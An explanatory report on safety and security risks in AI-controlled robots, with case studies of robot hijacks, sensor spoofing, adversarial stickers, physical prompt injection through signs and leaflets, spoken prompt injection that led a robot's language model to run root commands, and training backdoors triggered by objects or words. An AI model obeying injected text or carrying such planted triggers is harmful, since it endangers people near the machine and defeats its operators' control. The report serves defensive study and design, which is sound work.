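# Security and operator-interface risks in AI-controlled physical devices

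## What makes an AI-controlled machine safe, and what makes it secure?

An AI-controlled device is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses its actions with a learned model and carries them out physically. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, some warehouse robots and some medical machines. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, unlike older control software, which follows rules an engineer wrote. The operator is the person who commands or supervises the device, either on site or remotely. The operator interface is the set of displays, alarms, controls and spoken or written commands that connect the operator and the device.

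An AI-controlled machine is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of injury or damage, whatever the cause. It is secure if the device, its data and its commands are protected against people who mean to misuse them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both ideas. Their survey combines the two in one definition, under which a safe machine stays controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with human intent through faults, attacks and unusual surroundings. This definition is broad, since a machine can be uninterpretable and never injure anyone. The older, narrower sense of safety has the advantage that an accident investigator can apply it.

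### Once round the control loop

Sensors measure the surroundings, and the learned model turns those measurements and an instruction into a plan. A motion controller turns the plan into motor commands. The motors move the machine, which changes what the sensors measure next. The operator works in a second loop, watching displays and sending commands, and problems can enter at any point in either loop.

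Fog, glare, a dirty lens or drifting calibration can make a sensor miss an obstacle or detect one that isn't there. A person with a laser can cause the same errors in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Feng and colleagues observe that an attacker's pulse and an accidental reflection can produce the same false reading, and a car that brakes for a false obstacle brakes equally hard in either case.

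The learned model may misjudge a scene unlike anything in its training data, or produce a plan that omits an important step. An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a response that stays dormant until a particular sight or word triggers it. A misunderstanding can also occur without a fault or an attacker, when the wording of an instruction leads the model to a plan the speaker did not intend.

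The motion controller has to meet tight deadlines, and a late computation or a drifting parameter can make the machine lurch or oscillate. An attacker who has broken into the controller can command the motors directly, regardless of the model's plan. Below the controller, brakes and joint locks wear out or lose power. An attacker who alters the signals on their cables may cause the same kind of failure, such as a lock releasing under a heavy load.

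An AI-controlled machine changes its surroundings when it moves, and its next measurements come from those changed surroundings. An error in movement can therefore grow before anyone corrects it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone reads it.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, treats safety as a control problem in which a controller acts on a process and needs feedback to learn what its actions did. In *STPA intro*, Thomas (2020) makes the controller a human operator and adds a box to the control diagram for what that person believes about the machine. In his example, from the last seconds before an airliner crash, the pilot commanded the nose up at low airspeed, believing that the automatic throttle would add thrust. The cockpit gave too little information to show whether the throttle would leave its holding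 mode. Thomas adds that the accident had many other factors.

*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on machines that couple computers to physical processes, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures in the control loop. A fault is a deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal. An error is the resulting deviation in the machine's estimate of its state, and a failure occurs when the error breaks a condition critical to safety or to the task. The review defines an attack as a way of causing faults on purpose.

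### Hazards, safety functions and vulnerabilities

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state that, together with worst-case surroundings, will lead to a loss. A vehicle that fails to keep its distance from obstacles is in such a state even if it hits nothing. Under this definition, brake failure and a distracted operator are causes of hazards, not hazards themselves. According to *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), the general machinery standard, ISO 12100, instead defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface or a heavy load. Under the standard, a hazardous situation arises when a person comes within reach of the hazard, and harm is the injury or damage that may follow.

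Either definition works for a hotplate. For a machine that moves, the state-based definition is more useful, because a designer can't eliminate a robot's weight but can stop it from moving fast towards a person. Under this definition, the hazard is also the same whether a worn bearing or an intruder caused it.

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, using wording from IEC 61511, a standard for industrial process plants. The definition of safety rules out only "unacceptable" risk, so some risk remains. The *IEC61508 Guide*, which explains the broader standard for electronic safety equipment, also allows for some risk in its definition of safety.

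A safety function is a part of the device meant to prevent or end a hazard. *ANNIE* (2025), a study of safety violations by robots, uses two that are common where robots work near people. A monitored stop keeps a person and a dangerous tool from sharing a workspace while the robot operates. Speed-and-separation monitoring adjusts the robot's speed according to its distance from the nearest person. Such functions put the device into its safe state, the condition it should enter when something goes wrong. That state is usually a standstill, but stopping is sometimes a bad choice. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and Feng and colleagues note that a brake that engages unexpectedly at high speed can make a robot drop its load.

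In security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what they are not authorised to do. NIST, the American standards institute, lists several definitions, and the broadest cover any weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. A machine may have a vulnerability for years without anyone being harmed. An attack requires a person acting on purpose. The AMU Edge glossary, adapting older internet and government sources, defines an active attack as a deliberate assault meant to alter a system, its data or its operations.

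### Random failure and deliberate attack

Safety engineering developed around parts that wear out. In the traditional procedure, as Leveson and Thomas describe it, engineers divide the machine into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the figures. For example, if two brakes each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands (1/10,000 × 1/10,000).

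Even without an attack, one event can defeat several protections that engineers assumed would fail independently. Engineers call such an event a common cause. Leveson and Thomas cite lithium-ion aircraft batteries whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing the smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system.

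Software fits the scheme even less well because it does not wear out. In Leveson and Thomas's account of the Mars Polar Lander, no component failed. The landing-leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, as expected, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

Calculations that assume random failures don't apply when an adversary causes the failures. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, studied the exchanges of messages by which computers prove their identity to one another. Although these exchanges are typically only two to five messages long, a serious flaw in one published exchange went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped to design, for seventeen. They explain that the designer faces a machine whose answers are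 "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, writes that a reliable program has to survive Murphy's computer, where errors are random, while a secure program has to survive Satan's computer, where they are malicious.

An intruder who can disable one of the two brakes through the motion controller may well be able to disable the other the same way, and the figure of one in 100 million is no guide to how often that will happen. Timing matters as much, because an attacker can wait for the worst-case surroundings in the definition of a hazard, which are present in an accident only by chance. A phantom obstacle that appears at random will often appear on an empty road, but an attacker can make one appear when a lorry is close behind.

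Satan, however, is an idealised attacker. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banks and electricity meters in which the great majority of real security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management.

*Cyber LOPA* (2020) criticises the classical approach for counting only physical failures. It proposes including attacks in the same calculation, so that the reliability required of the electronics depends on resistance to attack as well as on how often physical parts fail. This requires a credible probability for attacks, which is a difficulty for any joint analysis of accidents and attacks that relies on probabilities. Past accident records may not provide one, because some of the faults they list may have been caused deliberately. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes an adversary who breaks in remotely, learns how the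 physical process behaves and then disturbs it, and notes that people often confuse such attacks with faults.

### What changes when a learned model steers

Feng and colleagues divide the history of robot safety into three stages, each adding to the ones before it. Functional safety, the oldest, guards against broken parts and faulty software. Physical safety, which arrived with robots that share a workspace with people, limits the force of contact. Behavioural safety, the newest and least codified, deals with machines that make wrong decisions even though every part works.

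That last concern is hard to avoid with a learned model. A traditional factory arm repeats a programmed path, so an engineer can check each movement against a list of hazards. A neural network may produce a different movement for every camera image, and nobody can list the images in advance. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, argues that success at a task does not establish safety, and that engineers must assess the integrated system under its operating conditions. It gives three examples that each need a different safeguard: a robot that crushes a cup, one that reaches for where an object used to be, and one that mixes incompatible cleaning agents.

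The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, leaves much of this work to the general risk assessment method in ISO 12100. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2011 edition treated its annex of significant hazards as a direct input to the analysis. The 2025 edition requires a risk assessment under ISO 12100 and mentions the annex only in an informative note.

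AI-controlled machines can now take instructions in ordinary language. A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs text, such as a plan. A vision-language-action model takes the same inputs but outputs robot movements. Either can receive a request that sounds harmless but isn't. In an example from Feng and colleagues, "Clean the spill" is a reasonable order only if a person or system has identified the liquid. A filter that looks for dangerous words would miss this request because it contains none. A poster telling robots to ignore their safety rules has no effect on a conventional machine, but a model that reads text through its camera may treat it as an order.

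Where people and robots work without fences between them and can touch, ISO/TS 15066, the specification for collaborative industrial robots, limits the force and pressure of contact. *Physical AI* explains that the specification distinguishes transient contact (roughly, a bump from which the person can recoil) from quasi-static contact (a squeeze against something fixed). It relates the speed of a transient contact to those limits through effective mass, contact area and the stiffness of the body. One can model the struck body part as a spring of stiffness k. The energy of the collision is ½μv², where v is the speed and μ is the effective mass of robot and body part together, and the energy stored in the spring is F²/2k, where F is the force. Setting the two equal, with F at its tolerable limit, gives a highest permissible speed of v = F/√(μk). Quadrupling the effective mass therefore halves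 the permissible speed. Overloading a cart or tampering with its speed limit can make it exceed the permissible speed.

The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), a proposal for machinery law, define a danger zone as any zone in or around a machine where a person's health or safety is at risk. A painted line can mark the zone around a bolted-down arm, but a mobile robot's danger zone moves with it.

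### How a fault crosses from one layer to another

Feng and colleagues divide the machine into four layers to trace problems through all of it. The driverless car in the last column is their example.

| Layer | What it contains | In a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interaction | Sensors, actuators, power supply, low-level communication | Cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning, steering, brakes |
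| System and middleware | Operating system, drivers, and the middleware that carries messages between programs | In-vehicle operating system, device drivers, communication software |
| Algorithm and decision | Perception, planning, control, large AI models | Localisation, prediction, planning, motion control |
| Cloud and data | Training, updates, data shared across a fleet | Online maps and models, remote diagnostics, over-the-air updates |

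Faults usually spread beyond the layer where they begin. In one example from the survey, an attacker fires a laser pulse at a sensor in the physical layer. The decision layer receives corrupted data and detects an object that does not exist. The planner then orders an emergency stop, which the physical layer carries out by braking hard. Dirt or fog can cause the same sequence.

Another chain starts in the middleware, where an intruder's program joins the robot's internal message traffic and sends a false speed command. The motors then exceed their safe range. The decision layer plays no part in this, so a better model would not have helped. A lost or stale message can cause a similar failure by accident. In the third chain, someone adds a poisoned example to the training data in the cloud layer, and the machine misbehaves only later, when a particular scene triggers the planted response.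 A corrupted update or a mismatch between software versions can cause accidental failures across the same boundary.

According to the survey, the weak points are the agreements between modules more than the modules themselves. For example, a message can be correctly formatted but half a second out of date, and a machine that acts on it may be responding logically to conditions that have since changed.

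Feng and colleagues present these chains as illustrations and leave a full classification to future work. They build their worked examples from published experiments, so the examples are good evidence that problems can cross the layers but little evidence of how often they do. The scheme also has no layer for the operator. A pilot's mistaken belief about a throttle, for example, has no obvious place in the table, so anyone tracing a misunderstanding also needs the control loop.

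### A delivery robot in a hospital

A hypothetical hospital delivery robot illustrates these terms. It is a wheeled cabinet, about chest height, that carries medicines, linen and laboratory samples between the pharmacy, the laboratory and the wards. It shares corridors and lifts with patients, visitors and staff. A nurse loads a drawer and gives the robot an instruction by voice or touchscreen, such as "Take this to ward 6 and wait for someone to sign."

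A vision-language model uses the instruction and camera images to produce a plan covering the route, the lift, where to wait and what to do about a bed parked across the corridor. A motion controller turns the plan into wheel speeds. A laser scanner low on the front sweeps the floor ahead and stops the motors when anything comes within a set distance. This stop is the robot's safety function, and it does not involve the model. The designers chose standing still with the brakes on as the safe state.

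One operator supervises several of these robots from a desk in another building. The screen shows a map, each robot's camera picture and current task, and a list of alarms. When a robot cannot decide how to proceed, it sends the operator a question, and the operator suggests a course while the robot keeps control of its own motion. This arrangement is called remote assistance. The screen also has a red software stop button. Clicking it sends a message over the hospital network to the robot's computer, which then commands the wheels to stop. The manufacturer delivers new versions of the model over the same network.

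## How does a break-in turn into dangerous motion?

An intruder who wants to drive the hospital robot into a patient first needs a way in, such as the wireless set-up, the hospital network or an account on the manufacturer's cloud service. They then have to take over a computer inside the robot that can send commands the motors obey. Even then, the laser scanner may stop the wheels before the robot reaches anyone.

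Security researchers often stop once they control the computer, and then describe the movements that could follow. A few have made a machine move. Controlling the computer doesn't prove that an attacker can move the machine, because a motor controller or a scanner can block a command from a hijacked computer, and only a trial shows whether it does.

### From Bluetooth to the legs of a humanoid

The Unitree G1 EDU is a Chinese humanoid robot that costs about $20,000 and weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, which describes two ways to gain root access to it. Root access is the highest level of privilege on a computer and lets a program read or change almost anything. Laflamme spent about three months on the work, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026).

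One of the two routes starts within Bluetooth range. When owners set up a G1, a phone app sends the robot the name and password of their Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth. The robot should accept these only from someone who holds its secret key. Laflamme found that it answered an opening request from any nearby device, without pairing, and sent back a locked package from which the key could be recovered. Only Unitree's cloud service could unlock the package, so an ownership check there would have stopped him at this point. The service made no such check and unlocked the package for anyone with a valid Unitree account, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

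With the key, Laflamme could change the Wi-Fi settings and make the robot join his own network. The program that received those settings did not check their length, so an overlong entry spilled into neighbouring memory, and he used the spill to run his own commands as root. Programmers have known about this type of error for decades, and a length check prevents it. The robot shuffled its memory addresses, a standard defence that makes such errors hard to exploit, but he used a flaw from the other route to find where the program was in memory.

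That other route needs no Bluetooth, only a connection to the robot's local network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists three weaknesses that combine. The robot passed messages from the network into its internal message traffic without checking who had sent them. It stored an unchanging key where any program could read it. Its AI chatbot's upload feature did not check where it saved files, so an intruder could plant a program in a folder that another part of the robot trusted. The robot then ran the planted program as root. Checking the sender of each message would have broken this chain, as would running only programs signed by the robot's maker. The chatbot's language model has no role in the attack, except that the upload feature was built for it.

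Both routes lead to the same computer, which Unitree calls the Locomotion PC. According to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Хакер, this computer runs the motors, camera, speaker and other key components. An intruder with root access therefore has no further boundary to cross before reaching the motors. In a more cautious design, the network-facing computer could request a movement, such as walking to the door, and a separate controller would check the request against speed and force limits before moving a joint.

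Laflamme writes that an intruder could tamper with the robot's perception and movement, disable its collision detection, or walk it off the premises. Neither Paganini nor The Hacker News describes a test in which he did any of this. Dangerous motion is therefore an inference here, though a fairly safe one, because the computer he controlled drives the robot's legs.

His remark about collision detection may matter most. If the check runs as software on the computer that the intruder has taken over, the same break-in produces the dangerous command and removes the protection against it. This is a common cause, as with the aircraft batteries. The hospital robot's scanner would survive such an attack if its wiring cut power to the motors directly, but not if it only reported to the hijacked computer. Cutting power creates a further problem for a humanoid, because a robot standing on two legs falls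 over when its motors lose power.

### How far others have confirmed the finding

According to Хакер, Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, all of the same hardware revision and with firmware (the software built into the device) from version 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. VulnCheck's advisory, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, credits him as the finder, so it isn't a second, independent test. Unitree's response is better evidence, because the company paid him a $5,000 reward and changed its own cloud service, and a manufacturer has little reason to pay for flaws that don't exist.

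It is less clear which robots are affected. The title of Laflamme's write-up, reproduced in Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), refers to any G1 within Bluetooth range. The Hacker News notes that Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed the flaws in other Unitree robots.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before the research came out. An intruder now needs an account tied to the particular robot, or a key obtained earlier. The day after publication, The Hacker News could not identify any firmware version that fixed the flaws inside the robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) later reported that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. Laflamme understands that this version blocks the attack but has not tested it.

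### Robots that researchers did make move

The security company DARKNAVY has made a hijacked G1 throw punches. Three of its researchers, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, described the work at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg, and heise's *39C3* reports on their talk.

Researchers took over the radio link between a Unitree G1 robot and its handheld controller. The link had no encryption and very weak authentication. In a recorded demonstration, they steered a G1 that they had never touched and whose pairing password they did not know. Strong authentication would have stopped them. Unitree told them that it could fix the flaw only in the next generation of hardware, so owners of existing robots cannot expect a software update for it.

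The researchers also broke into the G1 by speaking to it. The robot used a ChatGPT model to turn spoken instructions into actions, and the researchers found sentences that led the model to run system commands as root. In this technique, called prompt injection, a model follows text or speech as an order when it should treat it as ordinary input. This attack would not have worked if the model had been unable to run system commands, however badly it misread the sentences.

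Making the robot punch took more work. Unitree had heavily protected its motion-control software, partly to keep buyers of the cheaper version from unlocking movements they had not paid for, and the team needed two weeks to get past this protection. They then altered the software so that the robot struck a test dummy with powerful blows when someone spoke a codeword. No safety function stopped the arm. It is unclear from heise's account whether the researchers installed the altered software by radio or with physical access to the robot, so the punches may not have been part of the radio takeover.

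A demonstration for a journalist links a break-in to dangerous motion more directly. In Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, Xiao describes how a hacker first takes control remotely, then bypasses the official controller and drives the motors directly. Qu demonstrated this for the reporter. After about a minute, the light on the robot's head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. The company sells security and set the terms of the demonstration, but an outside witness saw the robot move and its operator lose control of it.

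*Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), an article by the investment firm Activant Capital, describes a similar scene at a security conference in Shanghai in late 2025, where a G1 hit a mannequin over the head after a single spoken command. The article says the attack then spread to other robots nearby. But heise's account of the Hamburg talk described a network of hijacked robots as still a theoretical possibility, and this more modest version seems safer to rely on.

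### What the Jeep's steering would not do

The best-known case of this kind involved a car with no learned model. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* describes how Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of parts of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee in 2015. They got in through the entertainment system, which had its own mobile-phone connection and a service that accepted commands without a password. The system's main processor could not send messages to the steering or the brakes, but a neighbouring chip could, and it accepted new software without checking who had written it. A signature check on that chip's software would have preserved the separation the engineers had built between the radio and the brakes.

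The researchers tried the attack while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* reporter, was driving. On a motorway they disabled the accelerator, and the car slowed to a crawl in traffic. Later, at low speed, they disabled the brakes, and the car slid into a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse, because the steering obeyed commands from the parking assistant only under parking conditions.

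Engineers normally add that kind of restriction to guard against malfunction, so that a faulty parking assistant can't swerve the car at speed. It also limited the intruders until 2016, when Miller and Valasek found a way around it and steered at higher speeds, using a laptop plugged into the car. By then, Fiat Chrysler had recalled 1.4 million vehicles to correct the software, and the mobile network had blocked the traffic that the remote attack relied on.

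A limit inside the steering or the joint controller can reduce the harm from a break-in even if its designers never thought about intruders. Nothing in the published accounts of the G1 suggests that a similar limit prevented the punches.

### Commands that never reach the AI model

Much research on the safety of AI-controlled robots concerns whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether a clever speaker can persuade it to comply. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the rest of the system on the Unitree Go2, a dog-sized, four-legged robot. They took apart its phone app, recorded its wireless traffic and probed its cloud service and circuit boards. They found ten vulnerabilities, which they call the "Ten Sins", and only one concerns the AI model.

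The clearest example starts on the operator's phone. The Go2 app contains a small relay that passes movement commands to the robot. The relay was meant for the app's own use, but any other program on the phone could send it commands, and the app forwarded them without checking where they came from. The commands have a predictable format and carry no proof of who issued them. A malicious game on the phone could therefore make the robot walk without the instruction passing through the language model, so even a model that refused every harmful spoken request could not prevent the movement.

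Other flaws lead to the same result. The robot accepted remote logins with a factory password that owners never had to change, and whoever logged in could alter the control programs or switch off safety software. A nearby stranger could register a new or freshly reset robot in their own name before the buyer did. Someone with a cable and a few minutes alone with the robot could replace all of its software.

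The flaw in the model itself was that it refused improper requests in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese with insults and unsafe role-play. Huang and colleagues observed this only in speech, but they argue that the same inconsistency could lead to unsafe movement in a robot that acts on spoken requests.

They also say little about motion in general. They list motion tests among their methods but report no trial in which the Go2 walked on a forged command. Their evidence is that commands could reach the legs without any check on the sender. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) adds some support from separate work on the same model, which Laflamme did with a researcher who goes by the name Ruikai. The two found that the Go2 ran programs as root in response to internal messages that required no authentication. They could also attach their program to a button on the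 robot's handheld controller, so that an operator would start it by pressing the button, with no reason to expect anything but the usual manoeuvre.

A study of one product from one company can't establish Huang and colleagues' belief that weaknesses like these run through the whole industry. The DARKNAVY researchers themselves contrasted Unitree with Boston Dynamics, which has presented a detailed security design for its robot dog, Spot. Huang and colleagues' narrower argument is hard to fault. A well-behaved model protects against bad instructions given to it, but not against an intruder who can reach the motors by another path. They therefore recommend giving each robot its own keys, requiring proof of the sender with every movement command, and separating the circuits that drive the motors from the software that holds conversations. That separation also helps when an intruder gets in through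 the model, as in DARKNAVY's spoken attack.

### From one machine to a fleet

Laflamme calls his attack on the G1 "wormable" because it can spread from robot to robot, as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. A hijacked G1 can use its own Bluetooth radio to run the whole attack on the next G1 within range, without further help from a person. He tried this with two robots in one room. The attack was so convenient because the cloud service would supply any robot's key, and Unitree's fix in July broke that exact sequence. Nobody has measured how fast such an attack would have spread through a warehouse with walls, interference and robots at different firmware versions.

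Robots from the same manufacturer can share firmware and encryption keys, which helps attackers. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2025, also in the Bluetooth set-up of the Wi-Fi connection, affected Unitree's Go2, G1, H1 and B2 because they shared firmware. Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, found that all G1s and several other models contained the same built-in encryption key, so an attacker who extracted it from one robot had the key to the rest, as reported in Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*. Huang and colleagues found the same practice in the Go2.

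A shared key or a shared programming error can expose a whole fleet at once. Giving each robot its own key would not fix a shared programming error, but it would make an attacker start again with every machine.

Attackers could also reach many machines through updates. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how someone could recover the key that protects Unitree's firmware, alter an update and have the robot accept it. As of 26 February 2026, the flaw appeared to affect every product the company sold. An attacker would still have to deliver the altered update to the robots. If the manufacturer signed its updates with a key that only it held, each robot could reject an altered one. The hospital robot, which receives new versions of its model over the network, would need the same protection.

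An attacker may not need to be near a device that connects to a cloud service. A researcher known as tokay0 examined robot vacuums made by Shark. Each vacuum uses a digital certificate to identify itself to the company's cloud. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a certificate taken from one vacuum also let its holder send commands to others in the same cloud region. He bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also see the live camera feed, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

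He then watched one region for 24 hours and counted more than 1.5 million serial numbers, of which about 674,000 gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He did not try to control those machines, and demonstrated the takeover only on one vacuum that he owned. Limiting each certificate to its own machine would have prevented the takeover. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the flaw in the cloud by 20 July 2026, so owners had nothing to install. A flaw in a central service can expose a whole fleet, but the manufacturer can also fix it for the whole fleet in an afternoon, which Unitree could not do for its radio link.

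### Keeping the machine on a closed network

Owners waiting for a fix can try to keep strangers off the network. After the 2025 Unitree flaw, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, advised owners to connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and switch off Bluetooth, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

Industrial robots have also long relied on network isolation for protection. Operators use PolyScope software to program and run arms made by Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer whose products often work beside people without a fence. Because of a PolyScope vulnerability catalogued in 2026 as CVE-2026-8153, an affected arm depends on its network being isolated. That may be adequate in a well-run factory, but a technician's infected laptop or a badly configured router can end the isolation without anyone noticing.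 A separate safety system limits the arms' speed and force, so the flaw alone does not prove that an intruder could injure someone. The danger depends on whether those limits still hold after PolyScope is compromised.

Network isolation suits an arm bolted to a factory floor better than the hospital robot. Disconnecting the robot from the hospital network would keep an intruder out, but it would also leave the remote operator no way to stop the robot, because the red stop button works over the same network.

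## Can the machine be misled without anyone breaking into it?

A visitor could mislead the hospital robot by shining a laser at its scanner or taping a notice to the wall, even if the robot were disconnected from the network. The robot has to take in light, sound and writing to do its job, and anyone in the corridor can supply some of that input. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes how an error in sensing carries through to a robot's reasoning, plan and movements.

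### False signals to the sensors

A sensor turns a physical signal into numbers, but it usually has no way to verify the signal's source. An attacker can spoof the sensor by sending a false signal that it accepts as real, or jam it by drowning out the real signal with noise.

Besides false laser echoes, attackers can use radio and sound. Signals from positioning satellites are so faint at ground level that a nearby radio transmitter can override them and make the receiver calculate a wrong position. Sound can carry false commands to a microphone. It can also shake the tiny vibrating parts inside some gyroscopes, making a drone correct for a rotation that never happened.

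Some of the clearest real incidents come from aviation. VicOne, a Taiwanese company that sells security for cars and robots, listed several for iThome's *當Physical AI走進現實* (2026), a report from a security conference in Taiwan. False satellite signals affected more than 800 flights at several Indian airports, and interference disturbed the navigation of a Dutch airliner. The number of affected flights can't be used to calculate a success rate because it leaves out any aircraft that received the same signals and flew on normally.

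VicOne's chief executive also told iThome that the public catalogue of vulnerabilities has almost no entries for attacks on sensors. This is partly because the catalogue lists flaws in particular products, and a lidar that accepts a matching pulse is working as designed. The lack of an entry for a robot's lidar therefore doesn't mean that nobody can deceive it.

Spoofing has practical limits. A laser needs a clear line to the sensor and has to stay on target as the machine moves, while walls and distance weaken a radio signal. A machine can also compare readings from its sensors. If the satellite receiver shows a jump of 50 metres but the wheels have not turned, the receiver is probably wrong. This check is less useful against an attacker who shifts the reported position slowly or spoofs both sensors. Li and colleagues list the fragility of such combined sensing among the problems researchers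 have overlooked.

The harm also depends on which way the sensor errs. A phantom obstacle would stop the hospital robot in the corridor and delay a patient's medicine. An attack that hid a real person from the scanner would defeat the robot's safety function.

### Pictures and objects that mislead the model

A model can misidentify an object even when the camera is working properly. Neural networks recognise objects by numerical patterns that need not match what people notice. An attacker can therefore compute a pattern that, when added to a road sign, changes how the network classifies it, even though a person would see only some odd marks.

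Li and colleagues separate digital attacks, which alter the pixels, from physical ones, which alter the scene with a sticker, paint or projected light. Only the physical kind clearly works without access to the device, because altering pixels requires intercepting the image between the camera and the model. They also separate attackers who know the model's internal workings from those who can see only its inputs and outputs. The first group is larger than it may seem, because many robot makers use open models that anyone can download and study.

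A sticker has to work from every angle and distance at which the camera sees it, and in any lighting. It may also have no effect on a different model, or on the same model after an update.

Most studies of such attacks count any malfunction as a success, but *ANNIE* argues that a robot that stalls or drops its task has not necessarily endangered anyone. In its notation, X is the sensor input, f is the robot's control policy, and Φ is the state of the robot and its surroundings after it acts. The attacker looks for the smallest change θ to the input for which Φ(f(X + θ)) lies outside the set of safe states. Only spoiling the task is easier, because a robot can fail at it in many harmless ways.

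*ANNIE* defines the safe states with three rules based on ISO/TS 15066. A robot holding a dangerous tool must keep a minimum distance from people, and breaking this rule is a critical violation. The robot's hand and the objects it handles must stay below set speeds, and exceeding them is a dangerous violation. Touching a forbidden object is a risky violation, the mildest of the three.

The study tested its attack on two robot-control models, ACT and Baku, using nine scenarios and more than 2,400 recorded sequences of video and action. On average, the attack succeeded in 52% of critical cases, 67% of dangerous ones and 50% of risky ones. Making an arm move too fast was easier than steering a blade towards a person, perhaps because the second requires a series of errors in the same direction.

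To produce such a series, *ANNIE* uses an extra model that breaks the attacker's long-term aim into a separate target for each video frame. A sticker on a wall cannot change from one frame to the next, so the averages apply more to an attacker who can alter the video stream than to one who can only print a sticker. The percentages come from the study's benchmark, not from its experiments on a physical robot.

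### Writing that the robot takes for an order

A model that can read a door sign can also read a sign put up by an attacker. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026) explains why this method suits an attacker. Ordinary prompt injection requires a way to get text into the model, such as through the user's message or a retrieved document, and outsiders often have none. Text in the scene reaches the model through the camera. The model converts the picture and the operator's instruction into the same kind of internal data, so nothing guarantees that it will treat only the operator's instruction as an order.

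Maciej Buszko, a graduate student in Alvaro Cardenas's security course at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had the idea of testing this on robots. Cardenas expects vision-language models to play a major role in future robots because people can interact with them naturally, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026).

VicOne demonstrated the effect on a robot dog at the CYBERSEC 2026 conference, with iThome watching. The company had trained the dog's model to make the dog take a fighting stance when shown a picture of a boxer and draw a heart with its front legs when shown a picture of a smiling woman. A researcher then laid a conference leaflet over the picture of the woman. The leaflet included phrases about combat and hostility in large bold type. After a moment, the dog raised its legs and punched.

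VicOne trained the model and sells protection against such attacks, and iThome doesn't report how many attempts were made or whether any failed. It also doesn't mention a trial with a harmless leaflet. That would have made the result easier to interpret, because the leaflet covered part of the picture and the dog had learned only a few responses, one of them to a boxer. The dog may have followed the text as an order, or the words about fighting may have made the scene look more like the boxer. A defence that distinguishes orders from the rest of the scene would help only in the first case.

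An attack of this kind fails if the text is too small, too far away or outside the camera's view. It also cannot make the robot perform a movement it is physically incapable of. The hospital robot's scanner does not process text, so a notice that misled the planner would not disable the emergency stop.

### A model that someone tampered with before delivery

A response planted in the model during training, which security researchers call a backdoor, requires no access to the finished robot.

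The trigger may be an ordinary object. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a compact disc as the trigger for a small desktop robot arm, the myCobot 280. When the disc was in view, the arm reversed its instructions, so when told "Put rubbish in bin", it tried to put the bin in the rubbish. *Shortcut-Enhanced Multimodal Backdoor Attack in Vision-guided Robot Grasping*, by Li, Gao and Chong, describes an attack in which a trigger changes the score a robot uses to choose what to grasp.

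A team at Binghamton University in New York State instead used trigger words in its attack, which it presented along with a defence at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) covers a common arrangement in which robots send their instructions to a language model on a central server. A company can adapt that model to kitchen work, for example, without changing the model itself, by training a soft prompt, a short block of numbers that accompanies every instruction and steers the answer.

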